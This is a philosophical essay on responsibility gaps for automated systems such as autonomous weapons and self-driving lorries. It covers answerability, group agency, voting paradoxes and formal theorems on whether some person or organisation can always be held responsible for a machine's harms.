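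Himmelreich thinks military commanders will usually meet the knowledge condition as well. Anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target, and armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often the weapons fail. A paper from HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, similarly argues that if politicians and their commanders knew, or should have known, that an unpredictable weapon might kill a great many people, there is no gap in moral responsibility, though there may be one in law.

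This answers only part of Sparrow's charge. The commander's control over the probabilistic outcome is little more than control over whether to send the weapon, and Sparrow never denied that she has that. Himmelreich accepts that she is not responsible for the particular bombing. She is responsible for taking the risk, and she can answer for that without being punished for the machine's choice. This seems fair to her, but it has an odd consequence. Two commanders who send identical weapons on identical patrols take the same risk, so they bear the same responsibility even if only one of the weapons kills surrendering soldiers. Philosophers who think luck should make no difference to responsibility will accept this. But the dead soldiers' families have a complaint against only one of the commanders. Himmelreich notes that a theory of tracing could explain why, since it would make that commander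 responsible for the deaths themselves, as results of an order she controlled.

His definition also depends on a chain of command in which no two officers are in charge of the same thing. If a second officer would have ordered the same strike, the compound would have been bombed even without the first officer's order. The second condition then fails, so by his definition the first officer did not control the bombing she ordered. Overlapping roles are less of a problem for Schulzke, who in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* sees the military hierarchy as a system that distributes responsibility among its members.

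### Machines that work under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, rejects the assumption that automated cars and military robots act on their own. He thinks an automated car is a kind of agent, because it pursues a goal, adjusts to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But people choose where it goes, and they can stop it or change its software. Nyholm compares two children whose parents are watching them. One plays with toys because it wants to, and acts alone. The other rakes leaves because a parent told it to, and the parent checks that it does the job properly. Nyholm says this child and its parent are acting together, even if the child does all the raking. He thinks automated cars and military robots are like the child raking leaves.

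In such a partnership, the responsible party may be the one who does less of the work. If an adult takes a small child to rob a bank, and the child holds the gun, the adult is responsible. Nyholm concludes that humans are responsible for what a machine does if they set its task, supervise it and can stop or update it. He finds it difficult to say which humans are responsible.

After two crashes in 2016, the companies involved gave different answers about who was responsible. In February a Google test car hit a bus in California, and Google admitted that it bore "some responsibility". In May a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the car. Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks that either answer can make sense, depending on who was supervising. He suggests asking who can start or stop the machine,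 who is best placed to watch it, whose preferences it follows and who roughly understands how it works. Ownership also matters, but he leaves open how the owner and the manufacturer should share responsibility when the owner chooses the destination and the manufacturer decides how the car drives.

The bank robbery is a misleading comparison because the adult wanted the robbery, whereas someone who sends a car to the supermarket does not want it to crash. A closer comparison would be the child with the rake swinging it and hitting a neighbour. People would then ask whether the parent was paying attention and could have stopped the child, which brings back the control condition.

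Nyholm also counts both intervening in time to prevent a harm and making changes afterwards as supervision. A driver who is ready to take the wheel may be able to prevent a crash, but an engineer who updates the software afterwards can prevent only later crashes, and a commander who stops using a robot after it has killed the wrong people can prevent only further deaths. The engineer and the commander have forward-looking responsibility, but this does not make them culpable for the first crash or the first deaths. Nyholm's better argument for blaming them is that if someone chooses to use a dangerous machine that runs on a randomising algorithm, we can hold them responsible for the harm even though they could not predict it. This is close to Himmelreich's point about risk, and it does not depend on whether people and machines really act together.

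Nyholm accepts that there could be a true gap if people could no longer control, update or stop a machine. He imagines a military robot that appears on a battlefield out of thin air. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives more realistic examples. The owner of a software agent may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. An owner who is hiding is still responsible but has to be found. If the owner has died, nobody is operating the agent, though whoever released it without an off switch may have been at fault.

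### Why the lorry driver owes an answer

Kiener does not require control at all. He argues that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

1. She caused it.
2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child by bad luck, meets both conditions, so he owes the parents an answer even though he took every care. A witness could tell them what happened, but the driver also has to explain why he drove as he did and assure them that he took care. Kiener adds that the parents may ask for this even if they already know that he was careful, because they are entitled to hear it from him. This duty differs from strict liability because the driver can avoid blame by showing that he was careful.

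Kiener bases his argument on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today and doesn't, he should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer prevent the death, so Kiener argues that the next best thing is for him to acknowledge his part in it and explain himself to the parents, because dismissing it would treat them with contempt.

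The comparison with the father is not exact, because the father did not do what he had reason to do, whereas the driver did everything his obligation required. Kiener replies that the driver still failed in a sense, because the accident was what he had been trying to prevent. This stretches Gardner's idea. A critic could say that the driver owes the parents only the sympathy that anyone at the scene would owe them, but the parents do seem to have a claim on him that they do not have on a passer-by. Kiener admits that his argument is not conclusive, but he thinks answerability best explains what the driver ought to do.

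### An automated lorry

Kiener then imagines that software was driving the lorry. Engineers wrote the code that moves the lorry and combines its sensor data. Testers simulated unusual situations, compliance officers checked the software against safety standards, and designers decided which alerts the user would see. The user was supposed to stay alert. All of them had a general obligation to guard against collisions, and each had more specific obligations that came with their role.

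It is less obvious whether they all caused the harm. Kiener considers several cases involving Carol, who develops a vehicle's software, and Dan, who uses the vehicle. In the first, a fault in Carol's software and an unlucky combination of Dan's settings each make the vehicle speed up, and either would have been enough to cause the crash. Neither was careless. Kiener argues that both are fully answerable, because neither can use the other as an excuse. He draws on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it.

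Suppose instead that Dan's settings cause the crash, and that Carol's backup system would otherwise have caused it a moment later. Only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system did nothing.

Kiener thinks joint causation is the most common case. For example, Carol's software speeds the vehicle up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. On a foggy day the vehicle speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, so Carol and Dan each contributed to it.

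How much Carol and Dan each contributed to this crash depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, each contributed less than they would have to a crash that either could have caused alone. If it means making a difference to whether something happens, each contributed more, because this crash would not have happened without both of them. Kiener does not have to choose between these theories, because he thinks people are either answerable or not. A larger contribution makes the obligation to answer stronger and may be a reason to approach the person who made it first.

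Kiener concludes that when an automated lorry hits a pedestrian, a great many people are likely to be answerable, which he calls responsibility abundance. His view is compatible with much of what believers in gaps say. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on emergency teams of people and robot swarms, describes a gap as a harm for which no single link in the chain from design to use can rightly be blamed. Kiener could agree and add that the people at every link still owe the victim an answer.

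An abundance of responsible people creates a new difficulty. The pedestrian's family cannot question everyone, but Kiener thinks it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few people. There is also a risk that nobody will come forward. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on software that helps doctors make decisions, compares this risk to the bystander effect, in which people do nothing because others could act.

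Kiener suggests that someone could volunteer to answer, but his remarks about larger contributions point to another solution. If it is right to approach the largest contributors first, the choice of whom to ask is not arbitrary. The family might begin with whoever decided that the lorry was ready for public roads, and question the testers only if those answers gave them a reason to.

### Whether an answer is enough

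One objection is that the gap was supposed to be a lack of blame, which answers do not supply. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but this is not a gap because nobody needs to be. He thinks that if victims could get answers under a fair and workable system, there would be no further need for blame, unless the answers showed that someone was at fault. Anyone who still believes in a gap has to explain what blame would add.

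This is convincing for the lorry, because if everyone took care, blaming someone would only create a scapegoat. It is less convincing for the weapon that killed forty surrendering soldiers, since a human who did that would deserve much worse than having to explain the decision. There could still be what Da Silva calls a partial gap, because a commander's explanation may fall well short of the amount of responsibility the killings seem to warrant. If Kiener replied that our intuitions about the amount are wrong, he would be agreeing with Hindriks and Veluwenkamp that no one needs to be culpable, and answerability would not have filled the culpability gap.

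Carol's answers may also be worse than the lorry driver's. He can tell the parents what he saw and why he was driving at that speed. Carol can explain why she trusted her software, but perhaps not why it failed to brake. Kiener says that a person can be answerable without being able to explain in detail what happened, and that "I did my best" is sometimes enough. The parents will probably accept that answer more easily from a driver than from a company that is still selling the same lorry, because they will want to know whether it could happen again.

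The objection that some contributions are too small to matter is harder to assess. A tester may have run a few routine simulations two years before the crash. Kiener argues that she is answerable however small her part was, because she would still insult the family if she walked away. But testers and compliance officers are there to catch other people's mistakes, so they usually contribute to a crash by failing to do something. Kiener sets aside how causation applies to omissions, so his conditions fit the engineer better than the tester. He points out that dropping the causal condition would make even more people answerable. His other condition excludes few people, because he holds that everyone who develops or uses AI has a general obligation to guard against its usual risks.

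### Roles that people cannot carry out

A role can also require more than the person in it can do. Suppose Dan's job is to watch the road and take over when necessary, but the lorry speeds up one second before it hits someone. He does not have enough time to react, and if his screen shows no warning, he does not have the information he needs either. A tester who reported the problem with fog may have had no authority to delay the lorry's release. Porter, Ryan and colleagues warn that when companies keep a human in the loop, the nearest operator may unfairly take the blame for failures they could hardly control or know about.

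This is a serious problem for a theory that relies on supervision, because Dan is a supervisor only in name. Nyholm can reply that his questions are about who can actually stop the machine, whatever their job title. If Dan could not stop it, responsibility moves to whoever decided that one second was enough. Kiener's account handles the case more easily because it makes Dan answerable whether or not he could have prevented the crash. "I had one second" is a good answer, and the family can learn from it whom to ask next. But other people may treat Dan's duty to answer as an admission of guilt, and a company that wants to protect itself has a reason to encourage this.

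*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use it as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. An officer who approves every target a machine suggests could say that he had no time to check them, but this is a good excuse only if he did not cause the shortage of time. He can be blamed for agreeing to a plan that gave him ten seconds for each target, but if his superiors forced the plan on him, they have to justify it.

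### Who gave up control and expected to benefit

Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, published in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*, proposes a rule for deciding who should bear responsibility when no one seems to. It should go primarily to people who meet two conditions:

1. They intentionally and voluntarily used some earlier control, which Gong calls prerequisite control, in a way that caused the later situation to be out of control.
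2. They expected to benefit personally when they did so.

Gong claims that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions.

In the case of the lorry, one such person might be the owner of a haulage business who replaced her drivers with automated lorries to save money. Each lorry had a person in control until she chose to end that. The manufacturer's executives would also qualify if they released the software because they expected to earn bonuses from it. Dan qualifies if he bought the lorry so that he could stop driving, but not if his employer put him in it. Carol is a doubtful case, since she wrote the software but may have had no say in whether anyone used it. The testers and compliance officers probably do not qualify, because they did not decide to hand control to the machine. Gong's rule therefore shortens Kiener's long list without being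 arbitrary.

The second condition is more debatable. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* gives the usual reasoning, that people who benefit from an activity should bear some of the responsibility for it, and suggests that some forms of strict liability are partly based on this. Expected profit is a good reason to make the owner of the haulage business pay the hospital bill, but a poor reason to blame her. There is nothing wrong with expecting a profit, and she may also have chosen automated lorries because they crash less often.

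Gong's claim that someone always meets both conditions also seems too strong. Suppose a hospital's own engineers build its learning lifts, and its director installs them so that emergency patients reach surgery sooner. She gives up control of the lifts but does not expect to gain personally. Gong could count her salary or reputation as a personal benefit, but then almost everyone who worked on the lorry would benefit too, and the list would be nearly as long as Kiener's.

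The haulage business may not have a single owner either. If its board voted for the automated lorries and the board members had little to gain personally, the business itself gave up control and expected to profit.

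## Whether an organisation can bear the responsibility

A haulage business can be to blame for replacing its drivers only if the business itself can make a decision that is more than the decisions of its directors. Some philosophers think an organisation can be responsible when none of its members is, because a group can reach a decision that all of its members oppose, even if everyone votes honestly and follows the rules.

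### A launch that most of the reviewers opposed

Suppose a company will launch its delivery robots if the system is safe enough and the oversight is adequate. It asks three reviewers to vote on each condition.

| Reviewer | Is the system safe enough? | Is the oversight adequate? | Should the company launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Colin | No | Yes | No |
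| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so under the company's rule the launch goes ahead, although Beth and Colin think it should not. If the reviewers voted on the launch itself, they would reject it, but then the company would have accepted both conditions and refused to act on them. Philosophers call this problem the discursive dilemma.

In this example one reviewer, Amir, wanted the launch. Pettit uses a version in which none of them does. Suppose there is a third condition, that the town has had enough warning, and only Amir thinks this condition is not met. Each condition still passes by two votes to one, so the company launches even though all three reviewers think it should not. Pettit argues that none of them is responsible for the result.

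Braham and van Hees disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*. Beth voted that the system was safe enough, and if she had voted the other way the robots would have stayed in the depot. Braham and van Hees think it is reasonable to vote against one's own belief to get the right result, so they hold that Beth could have stopped the launch and is responsible for it. In their view, a gap appears only if we assume that such voting is wrong. They had already complained in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that philosophers were "too quick" to infer a shortfall in individual responsibility from cases like this.

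This asks too much of a safety reviewer, because a company needs to know what its reviewers really think about safety. But if Beth saw the result, she had an honest option, which was to point out that nobody agreed with it and ask for another vote. If the reviewers sent in separate forms and never saw the result, the fault may lie with whoever designed the procedure, but only if that person should have foreseen the problem, and the discursive dilemma is not obvious to people who have never come across it. So there can be a launch that nobody wanted and for which no individual is to blame, though the table alone does not show this.

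### How an organisation can be an agent

Pettit and the philosopher Christian List developed a theory of such groups in their book *Group Agency* (2011). An organisation that makes plans and keeps to them needs consistent views, so it cannot adopt the majority view on every question. List explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the organisation's view on one question may therefore depend on what its members think about other questions. The reviewers' votes fully determine whether the company launches, but nobody could work out the company's decision just by asking each reviewer whether to launch. In extreme cases, no member shares the organisation's view.

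List counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and can act on those goals in light of its representations. He thinks firms and states qualify because social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of these organisations without treating them as agents. The pedestrians in a street do not together form an agent, and neither do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents. Some philosophers doubt that groups are agents. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account of how individuals coordinate their intentions. If there are only individuals who coordinate, blaming a company is only shorthand for blaming some of the people in it.

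Agency alone is not enough for responsibility, since a dog is an agent too. List adds three conditions:

1. The agent can judge what is right and wrong, and respond to those judgements.
2. It has the information it needs to judge its options, or reasonable access to that information.
3. It has the control it needs to choose between them.

List thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions, because they have compliance departments and ethics committees. Outsiders can give such a company moral reasons to change what it does, and it can reply with reasons of its own. For List, it matters only that the company as a whole responds to these reasons, however it does so. This is his answer to the possible objection that only the people inside the company understand them.

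This creates a problem for his main example, the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. List quotes a description of it as "infected with the disease of sloppiness". If a company is fit for blame only if it has good procedures, the sloppiest companies may escape blame. List could reply that a careless person still has the capacity to take care, and that the ferry company could have adopted better procedures at any time. He also proposes that regulators should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if their procedures make them fit to be held responsible.

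The second condition shows most clearly how an organisation can be at fault when its members are not. Suppose one company made the whole automated lorry that crashed in fog. Its software department knew that the lorry sometimes sped up when the fog briefly cleared, and its tyre department knew that the tyres gripped badly in the wet. Nobody in either department had reason to ask the other, so nobody knew how dangerous the combination was. But the company had both facts and could have put them together. A manager may be at fault for never setting up a procedure for this, but in a company that grew slowly, setting one up may never have been anyone's job.

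### Companies compared with machines

List describes group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social rather than electronic. Both are agents distinct from any individual human, and both can do serious harm. He argues that if companies can be responsible, an AI system could be too if it met the same three conditions, though he does not think existing systems do. For high-stakes uses, he would therefore require either a system that is fit to be held responsible or legal representatives who take on full responsibility for it, backed by assets or insurance.

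*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, calls the demand for moral machines too onerous and points out other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that a transfer of liability fills a gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. This limits List's proposal, because a company can agree in advance to pay for whatever its robots do, but that agreement cannot make it culpable for an accident it took every reasonable step to prevent.

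List himself notes that people make up a company, whereas they design and operate a machine. If the public blames a company, its employees can understand the criticism and change how the company works, but a robot contains nobody who could do this. The comparison is therefore a better argument for blaming the company that runs the robot than for blaming the robot.

A machine can also be part of the group. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* begins with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which patients caught HIV and hepatitis from contaminated blood products. It argues that each official's culpability might be very small, and that only the British state is fully culpable for the catastrophe. It extends this reasoning to groups that include machines, and argues that the human members of such a group will not always form a group agent by themselves.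 That could be true of a company whose software makes most of the decisions. But the more the group's judgements depend on the software, the more the group's fitness for blame depends on whether the software can respond to moral reasons.

### Three meanings of "the company is responsible"

When people say that a company is responsible for a crash, they may mean that the company itself is blameworthy, that its members share the blame, or that its members share the duty to repair the harm. One of these claims can be true when another is false. In the fog case, the company is blameworthy for failing to combine what its departments knew, but the software engineers are not.

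Members share the blame only if they did something wrong themselves. List says a member may be responsible for what an organisation does if they carried out the decision, authorised it, or designed the organisation's procedures. But a director who authorised a launch on good evidence is not at fault. List thinks the members' combined responsibility may therefore be less than the harm seems to call for. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that the organisation's own responsibility can sometimes make up the difference.

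A duty to repair can fall on people who are not to blame. An engineer who joined the lorry company last week may have to spend a year fixing its software, and shareholders will lose money if the company pays compensation. The philosopher Niël Conradie applies this idea to autonomous military systems. He argues that the collective to which such a system belongs can be responsible for what the system does, and that burdens then pass to the collective's members. A group's responsibility can therefore burden individuals, but they are not being blamed, and accepting the burden does not mean admitting fault.

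Blaming the organisation therefore fills a culpability gap only when the organisation was at fault and its members were either blameless or not at fault enough to match the harm. Suppose the army that killed the forty surrendering soldiers had tested the weapon thoroughly, had no way to make it safer and was right to use it. The gap would remain, because the army would have the same excuse as a commander who took every reasonable precaution.

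### Armies and arms companies

*Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (Taylor, 2021) brought group agency into the debate about autonomous weapons, particularly in relation to the military-industrial complex, the network of armed forces and companies that produces them. An army and an arms company each probably meet List's conditions for agency, but it is less clear that the two together do. They sign contracts and exchange specifications, but usually have no procedure for reaching a joint judgement about whether a weapon is safe. The manufacturer may know how the weapon performs in heavy rain, while only the army knows that it will rain where the weapon is going. Each organisation could then have an excuse, and the problem of many hands would recur among organisations instead of people.

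Taylor was more doubtful in 2024, concluding in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that collective responsibility would be "of limited use" in filling the gap. Some models of it do not apply to the use of AI, and those that do may not remove the problems people associate with an absence of responsibility. One such problem is that the people involved may take less care. If an army pays compensation from its general budget, for example, the officers who choose its weapons may hardly notice the expense.

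Wood (2024) replied that in almost all cases one or more humans are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows from it. Wood is right that somebody usually makes that decision. That person should have to explain it, but they are culpable for the deaths only if the decision was bad. "Everything that follows" also includes much that the person may have had no reason to expect.

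### Gaps, fragments and dictators

It would be useful to know whether an organisation could adopt rules that always leave some individual responsible. Braham and van Hees prove a theorem about this. They count a person as responsible for some feature of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. She can act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
2. Her action was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for that feature.
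3. She had another option that was less likely to make her a cause of it.

Braham and van Hees illustrate what they call fragmentation with a hiring committee that has three candidates. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The votes are tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. If a member backed Alice, that member is responsible for the fact that the job went to a social choice theorist, because the vote helped to create the tie and a vote for Charlie would have made this outcome less likely. That member is not responsible for the hiring of a man, because Alice was the only woman. A member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

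In symbols, let X be the set of possible outcomes, with at least three members. If the actual outcome is x, a feature of it is any set of outcomes that contains x but leaves out at least one member of X. The hiring of a man, for example, is the set {Ben, Charlie}. Let Fᵢ be the set of features for which person i is responsible on a particular occasion. A procedure can then have these properties:

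- **Complete:** on every occasion, each feature of the outcome is in Fᵢ for at least one person i, so there are no gaps.
- **Uniform:** on every occasion, Fᵢ = Fⱼ for any two people i and j who are responsible for anything, so there is no fragmentation.
- **Dictatorial:** some person can bring about any outcome in X, whatever the others do.

The theorem is that every complete and uniform procedure is dictatorial, so an organisation without a dictator must accept that gaps or fragmentation will sometimes be possible.

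This does not mean committees inevitably create gaps. Braham and van Hees recommend accepting fragmentation, because gaps could let culpable managers escape blame and dictators have too much power. Fragmentation still makes it harder to get an answer from a company. One director may be responsible for launching this year and another for choosing a cheap sensor, and people can keep arguing about which matters more.

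The result depends on treating almost any set of outcomes as a feature that someone should be responsible for. Many of these features are morally irrelevant, such as whether the new employee is bald. Braham and van Hees reply that their proof does not need all of them, but they leave open exactly which ones it needs. The theorem also guarantees only that a gap or fragmentation occurs on some possible occasion, which may never arise in practice. It also assumes that only individuals can be responsible, so someone who believes in group agents could assign the missing responsibility to the organisation.

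A complete procedure always leaves someone who meets the three conditions for responsibility, but it can still leave nobody culpable, because the conditions do not require fault. A committee member can meet all three after voting carefully on the best evidence available.

Braham and van Hees also describe gaps that arise from ignorance. If everyone has good reason to believe that a result is impossible, and it happens anyway, nobody had an option that seemed less likely to cause it. They think this is rare in committees but admit that the argument is unconvincing elsewhere. The hospital lifts that spread an infection come close to such a gap, and machines that learn could make such gaps more common.

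### Responsibility for leaving nobody responsible

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter test. Someone is responsible for a bad result only if they could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. In many US states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses and the state executes an innocent person. By this test, neither the board nor the governor is responsible. The board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, because the governor might have refused too, and the governor could do nothing once the board had refused.

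A company has the same problem if stopping a launch requires the agreement of both its safety board and its chief executive. The board could have supported stopping the launch, which would have given the chief executive the power to stop it and made the chief executive responsible for failing to do so. The board therefore has what Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible.

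To define it, they suppose that n agents act once each, in a fixed order, and that each knows what the earlier ones did. Let γ mean that the agents obeyed the rule, and let vᵢ stand for the action of agent i. Then:

- Agent i is responsible: Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ
- There is a gap: G = ¬γ ∧ ¬R₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Rₙ
- Agent i is second-order responsible: Rᵢ² = G ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ ¬G

In the first line, the agents broke the rule (¬γ), and agent i could have taken some action (∃vᵢ) that would have kept the rule whatever the later agents did (∀). The third line applies the same test to the gap. Third-order responsibility is responsibility for leaving nobody responsible at either of the lower orders, and so on.

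Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with three factories, A, B and C, that decide in that order whether to dump waste in a river. Each has enough waste to kill all the fish.

| What happens | Who is responsible | Order of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Only C dumps its waste | C | First |
| A does not dump, but B does | B | Second |
| A dumps its waste | A | Third |

If A dumps its waste, the fish die whatever B and C do. A could not have guaranteed their survival, because B or C might have killed them anyway. But if A had held back, either B or C would have been responsible for any deaths, at the second order or the first. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents act in order and it is possible to obey the rule, then whenever they break it, at least one of them is responsible at some order no higher than n.

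This apparent proof that there are no responsibility gaps uses a very thin notion of responsibility, as Jiang and Naumov's own example of a car crash shows. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind, which was too heavy to stop in time, hit his car and broke his neck. By their test, the uncle is the only person responsible, because driving on would have guaranteed that there was no collision, but few people would blame him for obeying the traffic light.

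The theorem also counts machines as agents. If a learning program makes the final choice, it may be the only agent that meets the test, so the original problem remains. Jiang and Naumov suggest that for now its owners and manufacturers should probably take on its responsibility, but that is a moral claim and not part of the proof. The assumption that everyone knows what happened earlier is optimistic for a large company, where a manager may approve a product without knowing that a tester reported a fault.

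The results are more useful as advice about the order in which to make decisions. In another example, Ann, Bob and Charles are competing in a dance contest that requires a woman and a man in matching colours. If they dress separately, none of them can guarantee a match. If the two men choose first and Ann can see their clothes, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a mismatch. Similarly, a company could give its last decision to one person who has seen all the test results and can still stop the launch. Naumov and a colleague had already proved that some procedures with several rounds avoid gaps only if there is always a point at which one person can guarantee either result. They called such a procedure an elected dictatorship.

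Checking a complicated procedure for gaps can be very hard. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d always reaches someone is among the hardest problems at level 2d + 1 of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks classes of problems by difficulty. For ordinary responsibility, where d = 1, this level is called Π₃. Checking that no two people are ever responsible at once is easier, at level Π₂. Surprisingly, checking for both properties together is also at Π₂, and so is easier than checking for gaps alone. Unless P equals NP, which is still an open question, no method can do any of these checks quickly for every procedure. A company with three reviewers can list the possibilities, but one with hundreds of interacting people and programs may be unable to.

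### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about organisations in which people and AI systems continually react to each other. They treat responsibility as something to divide into shares among individual people and machines, and impose four requirements:

1. Only those who affected the outcome receive a share.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability of that outcome, given what they did and knew.
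3. At least one share is above some minimum.
4. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose a trader and two trading programs form a loop in which each reacts to the others. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each program from 0 to 1 on how far it acts without human approval, and again on how far it forms beliefs independently of its supervisor. They multiply the two scores and call the lowest product in the loop Λ. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ, so k members together can receive at most k(1 − Λ) of the responsibility. If Λ is greater than 1 − 1/k, this total is less than 1, and the four requirements conflict. With three members, the threshold is about 0.667. In one of their examples Λ is 0.7, so the shares add up to at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility is left unassigned.

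The theorem's result depends mostly on the choice of outcomes. It concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect, so the bank that installed the trading programs receives no share of the responsibility. In real cases, somebody usually bought the programs, connected them and decided how much money they could risk. The model also assumes that each program's behaviour is a mixture of following human wishes and acting independently, and that the loop settles into a single stable pattern.

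The second requirement causes problems even when no machines are involved. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing her is one in six, so the requirement limits his share of the responsibility for her death to one sixth, and there is nobody else to take the rest. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that the requirements can always be met below their threshold, but to show this they assume that the probabilities add up to at least 1. In the outline of their main proof, they also argue that people who have little information about the programs cannot foresee the outcome, which does not follow if the outcome was very likely anyway.

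Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, which they acknowledge checks the model's consistency and not whether it describes real organisations. They also say the conflict disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. So their theorem gives people who accept its requirements a reason to consider collective responsibility, but it does not show that an organisation is at fault.

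### Whether blaming a company achieves anything

A company cannot feel guilt or suffer, so Sparrow's requirement that a responsible agent be able to suffer would rule out companies as well as robots. List's conditions do not mention feelings. A company can admit a fault, explain it, compensate the victims and change its procedures, which is much of what people want from a wrongdoer. This may not satisfy people who want the wrongdoer to suffer. A fine hurts shareholders, and perhaps employees, who may have had nothing to do with the crash. Blaming the company could therefore fill a culpability gap but leave Danaher's retribution gap open.

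Nobody can put a company in prison, but List suggests sanctions against its assets or its permission to operate. A transport company that loses its licence can no longer endanger anyone on the roads. A large fine is less certain to work, because a rich company may treat it as a cost of doing business.

Companies can also dissolve, leaving victims with nobody to sue. List would require organisations in high-stakes settings to have enough assets or insurance before they start operating. That would secure compensation, but an insurer cannot apologise on behalf of a company that no longer exists or explain why the company ignored a warning. The company was still at fault, so this is closer to a culprit dying before trial than to a responsibility gap in the strict sense.

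The worry about shielding individuals is more serious. If the public accepts that the company is to blame, its managers may find it easier to avoid questions about what they did. List treats the company's responsibility as an addition to theirs, so in theory this should not happen, but an investigation may stop once the company has paid. List mentions a suggestion that professions should bar people found guilty of misconduct from practising, which would at least still affect managers after they change jobs. Individuals can also shield companies. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber.

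The best reply to all these objections is that a company can change in ways that a guilty person often cannot. If a procedure was at fault, the company can replace it. The company with the three reviewers could give them a final vote on the launch, and the lorry manufacturer could make its software and tyre departments share their test results. Both companies could make these changes before anyone has settled who was to blame.

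## Whether forward-looking responsibility is enough

Several philosophers think the debate about machines has concentrated too much on fault. They ask instead who must prevent the next accident, repair the damage and explain what happened. If the lorry manufacturer makes its software and tyre departments share their test results, for example, it may prevent the next crash in fog.

Those questions usually have answers even when nobody is culpable. The manufacturer can change the software, the haulage company can pay the pedestrian's family, and the engineers can explain why they trusted the software in fog. But the family may have asked who wronged them, and a promise to do better next time does not answer that question.

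Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, discuss Sparrow's example of a weapon that kills surrendering soldiers. Other writers had suggested adjusting the weapon's program so that it would not do this again. Champagne and Tonkens agree that this is very important, but reply that nobody has yet answered for the first killing.

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, victims want to understand what happened and why, and whether it resulted from somebody's wrong behaviour. An investigator can answer the question about wrong behaviour by saying that nobody did anything wrong, though the family may not like this answer. But nobody is entitled to give it until someone has looked for a fault, so even people who care mainly about the future have to examine the past first.

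### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens want there always to be someone to punish. Before an army deploys autonomous weapons, a person of very high rank, such as a general or the president, would publicly agree to accept the blame for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. They agree with Sparrow that it is unfair to assign the blame to an officer who could not control the weapon, but they think it becomes fair if she volunteers. She can then be blamed for a killing even if she did not cause it in any other way. They compare her to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' conduct as part of the job. In return, the volunteer gets the prestige of the post, and she would also get the praise if the weapons behaved well.

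Champagne and Tonkens expect leaders to be more careful if they must sign for responsibility before autonomous weapons are deployed. A president who might go to prison for a massacre has a strong reason to test the weapons or leave them in storage. If nobody is willing to sign, nobody should deploy the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, who do not endorse such weapons, suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign, and think the replies might be enough to stop the weapons' development. A signature would count only if it was voluntary, and anyone who forced an officer to sign would be responsible instead.

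Kiener objects that a declaration cannot create a fault. A careless commander is to blame whether or not she signed anything, and if she took every care, signing does not make blame appropriate, just as people cannot make themselves deserve hatred by announcing that they do. Champagne and Tonkens could give up moral blame and propose a criminal penalty that does not require fault. But criminal law mostly keeps such penalties for minor offences that carry little stigma, and the offence here would be a war crime. Letting the commander decide case by case whether to accept the penalty would be fairer, but if she refused, there would again be nobody to punish.

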